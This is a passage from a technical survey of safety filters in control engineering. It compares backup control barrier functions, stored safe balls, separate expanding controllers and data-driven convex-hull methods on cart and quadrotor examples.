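Using this method with a learned model would require margins for the remaining uncertainty. If the control stays the same, an unknown push of up to 0.19 can shift the cart's position by 0.095 after one time unit and 0.38 after two. Dividing the path into short chains does not remove this error, because the cart takes just as long to reach the base set. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* cites versions of backup CBFs that are robust to disturbances, but these do not store balls.

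An earlier method allows for uncertainty, but only in linear systems. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, assume a known linear model plus a bounded disturbance. At each step, their program plans a path to a safe target set and surrounds it with a tube wide enough to contain the disturbed system. If the program later finds no new plan, the system follows the last one and then switches to the target set's own controller. Any set already known to be safe can serve as the target, so an engineer can enlarge the target repeatedly. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that filters of this kind do not require a large safe set in advance.

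### A separate controller for expansion

In a standard backup CBF, the backup controller has to keep the base set invariant and also bring distant states into it. A controller that does the first job provably may do the second badly. van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, therefore use a separate expanding controller outside the base set:

u = (1 − η(x))·u_expand(x) + η(x)·u_backup(x).

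The function η equals 1 throughout the base set and can fall smoothly to 0 just outside it. Only the backup controller acts inside the base set, so the set stays invariant. The region includes a state outside the base set only if the simulated path from that state is safe and reaches the base set in time. The engineer therefore doesn't have to prove anything about the expanding controller. A poor choice of expanding controller may add no states, but it cannot make the region unsafe if the model is correct.

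The paper's first example is the cart, again with |u| ≤ 1. The backup controller is u = −2x − 1.6v, and the proof requires u to stay within the limit throughout the base set. By the paper's numbers, the base set has an area of 0.63. The controller uses up to 99% of the permitted acceleration there, so with these gains a base set of the same shape can hardly be larger.

The expanding controller has no such restriction, so van Wijk and colleagues multiplied the gains by 30 and capped the control at its limits. They also tried an approximation of the controller that brings the system to the origin fastest. With a horizon of 2, both controllers gave much larger regions than the standard method.

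In a second simulation, a quadrotor had to land in a narrow space. It stayed safe with all three versions of the filter. The standard version hardly enlarged the base set. The version with a fixed expanding controller brought the quadrotor closer to the goal, but the quadrotor reached it only with the third version, which adjusted the expanding controller's gains during the flight.

The blended controller is itself a valid backup controller, so an engineer could also store balls along its paths. The gains would then have to stay fixed, because Uzun and Daş prove invariance for one fixed backup controller.

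### Growing a region from input and output records

*From Raw Data to Safety* (Bajelani and van Heusden, 2024) covers linear systems whose equations, number of state variables and time delay are all unknown. It uses a single record of past inputs and outputs in place of a model.

The method relies on the fact that weighted sums of a linear system's trajectories are also trajectories. The program cuts the record into overlapping windows of equal length. If the recorded input varied enough, every possible trajectory of that length is a weighted sum of these windows (Willems' fundamental lemma). The program can therefore predict the system's future by finding weights that reproduce its most recent inputs and outputs, which also replace the unmeasured state.

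The safe region starts as a single known rest point. At each control step, the filter looks for the safe input closest to the proposed one and a plan that ends in the current region. It then adds the latest state to a list, and the new region is the convex hull of the list, which contains all weighted averages of its states. If several states have safe continuations, the average of those continuations is a safe continuation from the average state because the system is linear and the limits are convex, but this argument fails for a nonlinear system.

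Such a hull is not always invariant, although Bajelani and van Heusden state that it is. For example, a cart that has just started to move right will be further right at the next step whatever the controller does, which puts it outside the hull of the states it has visited. The filter can still always find a plan, because the hull gains the cart's next state at every step. This argument requires the program to keep adding states, so an engineer who stops adding them needs another reason to trust the hull.

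Their simulated system is the cart with walls at ±1, but with a change of sign, steps of 0.1 time units and a one-step delay. The filter planned only six steps ahead. If every plan had to end at rest in the centre, the cart could never move more than about 0.09 from it, the furthest a cart at rest can return from in 0.6 time units. With the growing region, the output could reach its limits after 50 seconds. An offline version added states from planned trajectories instead of real ones and reached the same final region.

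The offline result shows that here too, the region grows without further learning of the dynamics. The first record already determines them completely, and the program only computes which states are safe. In this example, the condition on the input requires a record of at least 23 steps. The record must also be free of noise, and the method does not include a way to collect it safely. Overestimating the delay did no harm in the simulation, but for larger systems it leads to very high-dimensional polytopes.

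*Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) presents a method for nonlinear systems that builds a region inside the true safe set and enlarges it as new trajectories come in. The method requires no knowledge of the dynamics beyond a Lipschitz constant. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of data points. The method also computes the region on a grid, which makes it impractical for systems with many state variables.

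### Memory instead of optimisation

| Method | What the engineer needs | Work to enlarge the region | Work at each control step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer backup horizon | Exact model, base set and backup controller | None in advance | Simulate and check a longer path |
| Stored balls | The same | Simulate a path and check each ball | Simulate a short path, with one more constraint per ball |
| Separate expanding controller | The same, plus an expanding controller | Choose or adjust that controller | Simulate and check a path |
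| Hull of recorded states | Linear system, noise-free record and a rest point | Add a state to the list | Plan a path, with one more unknown weight per stored state |
| One polynomial h | Polynomial model and a valid first h | Non-convex search that may stop at a local optimum | Evaluate h and its gradient |

A single polynomial is harder to find than a set of balls but far more compact. A degree-four polynomial in six state variables has 210 coefficients, while the 6,229 balls in the quadrotor simulation need more than 43,000 numbers.

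The number of balls needed to fill a whole region grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the number of points in a grid does. Uzun and Daş avoid this by storing balls only along the backup paths that the drone's task requires. These balls form narrow tubes, and the simulation measures how low the drone can fly with them, not the volume of the region.
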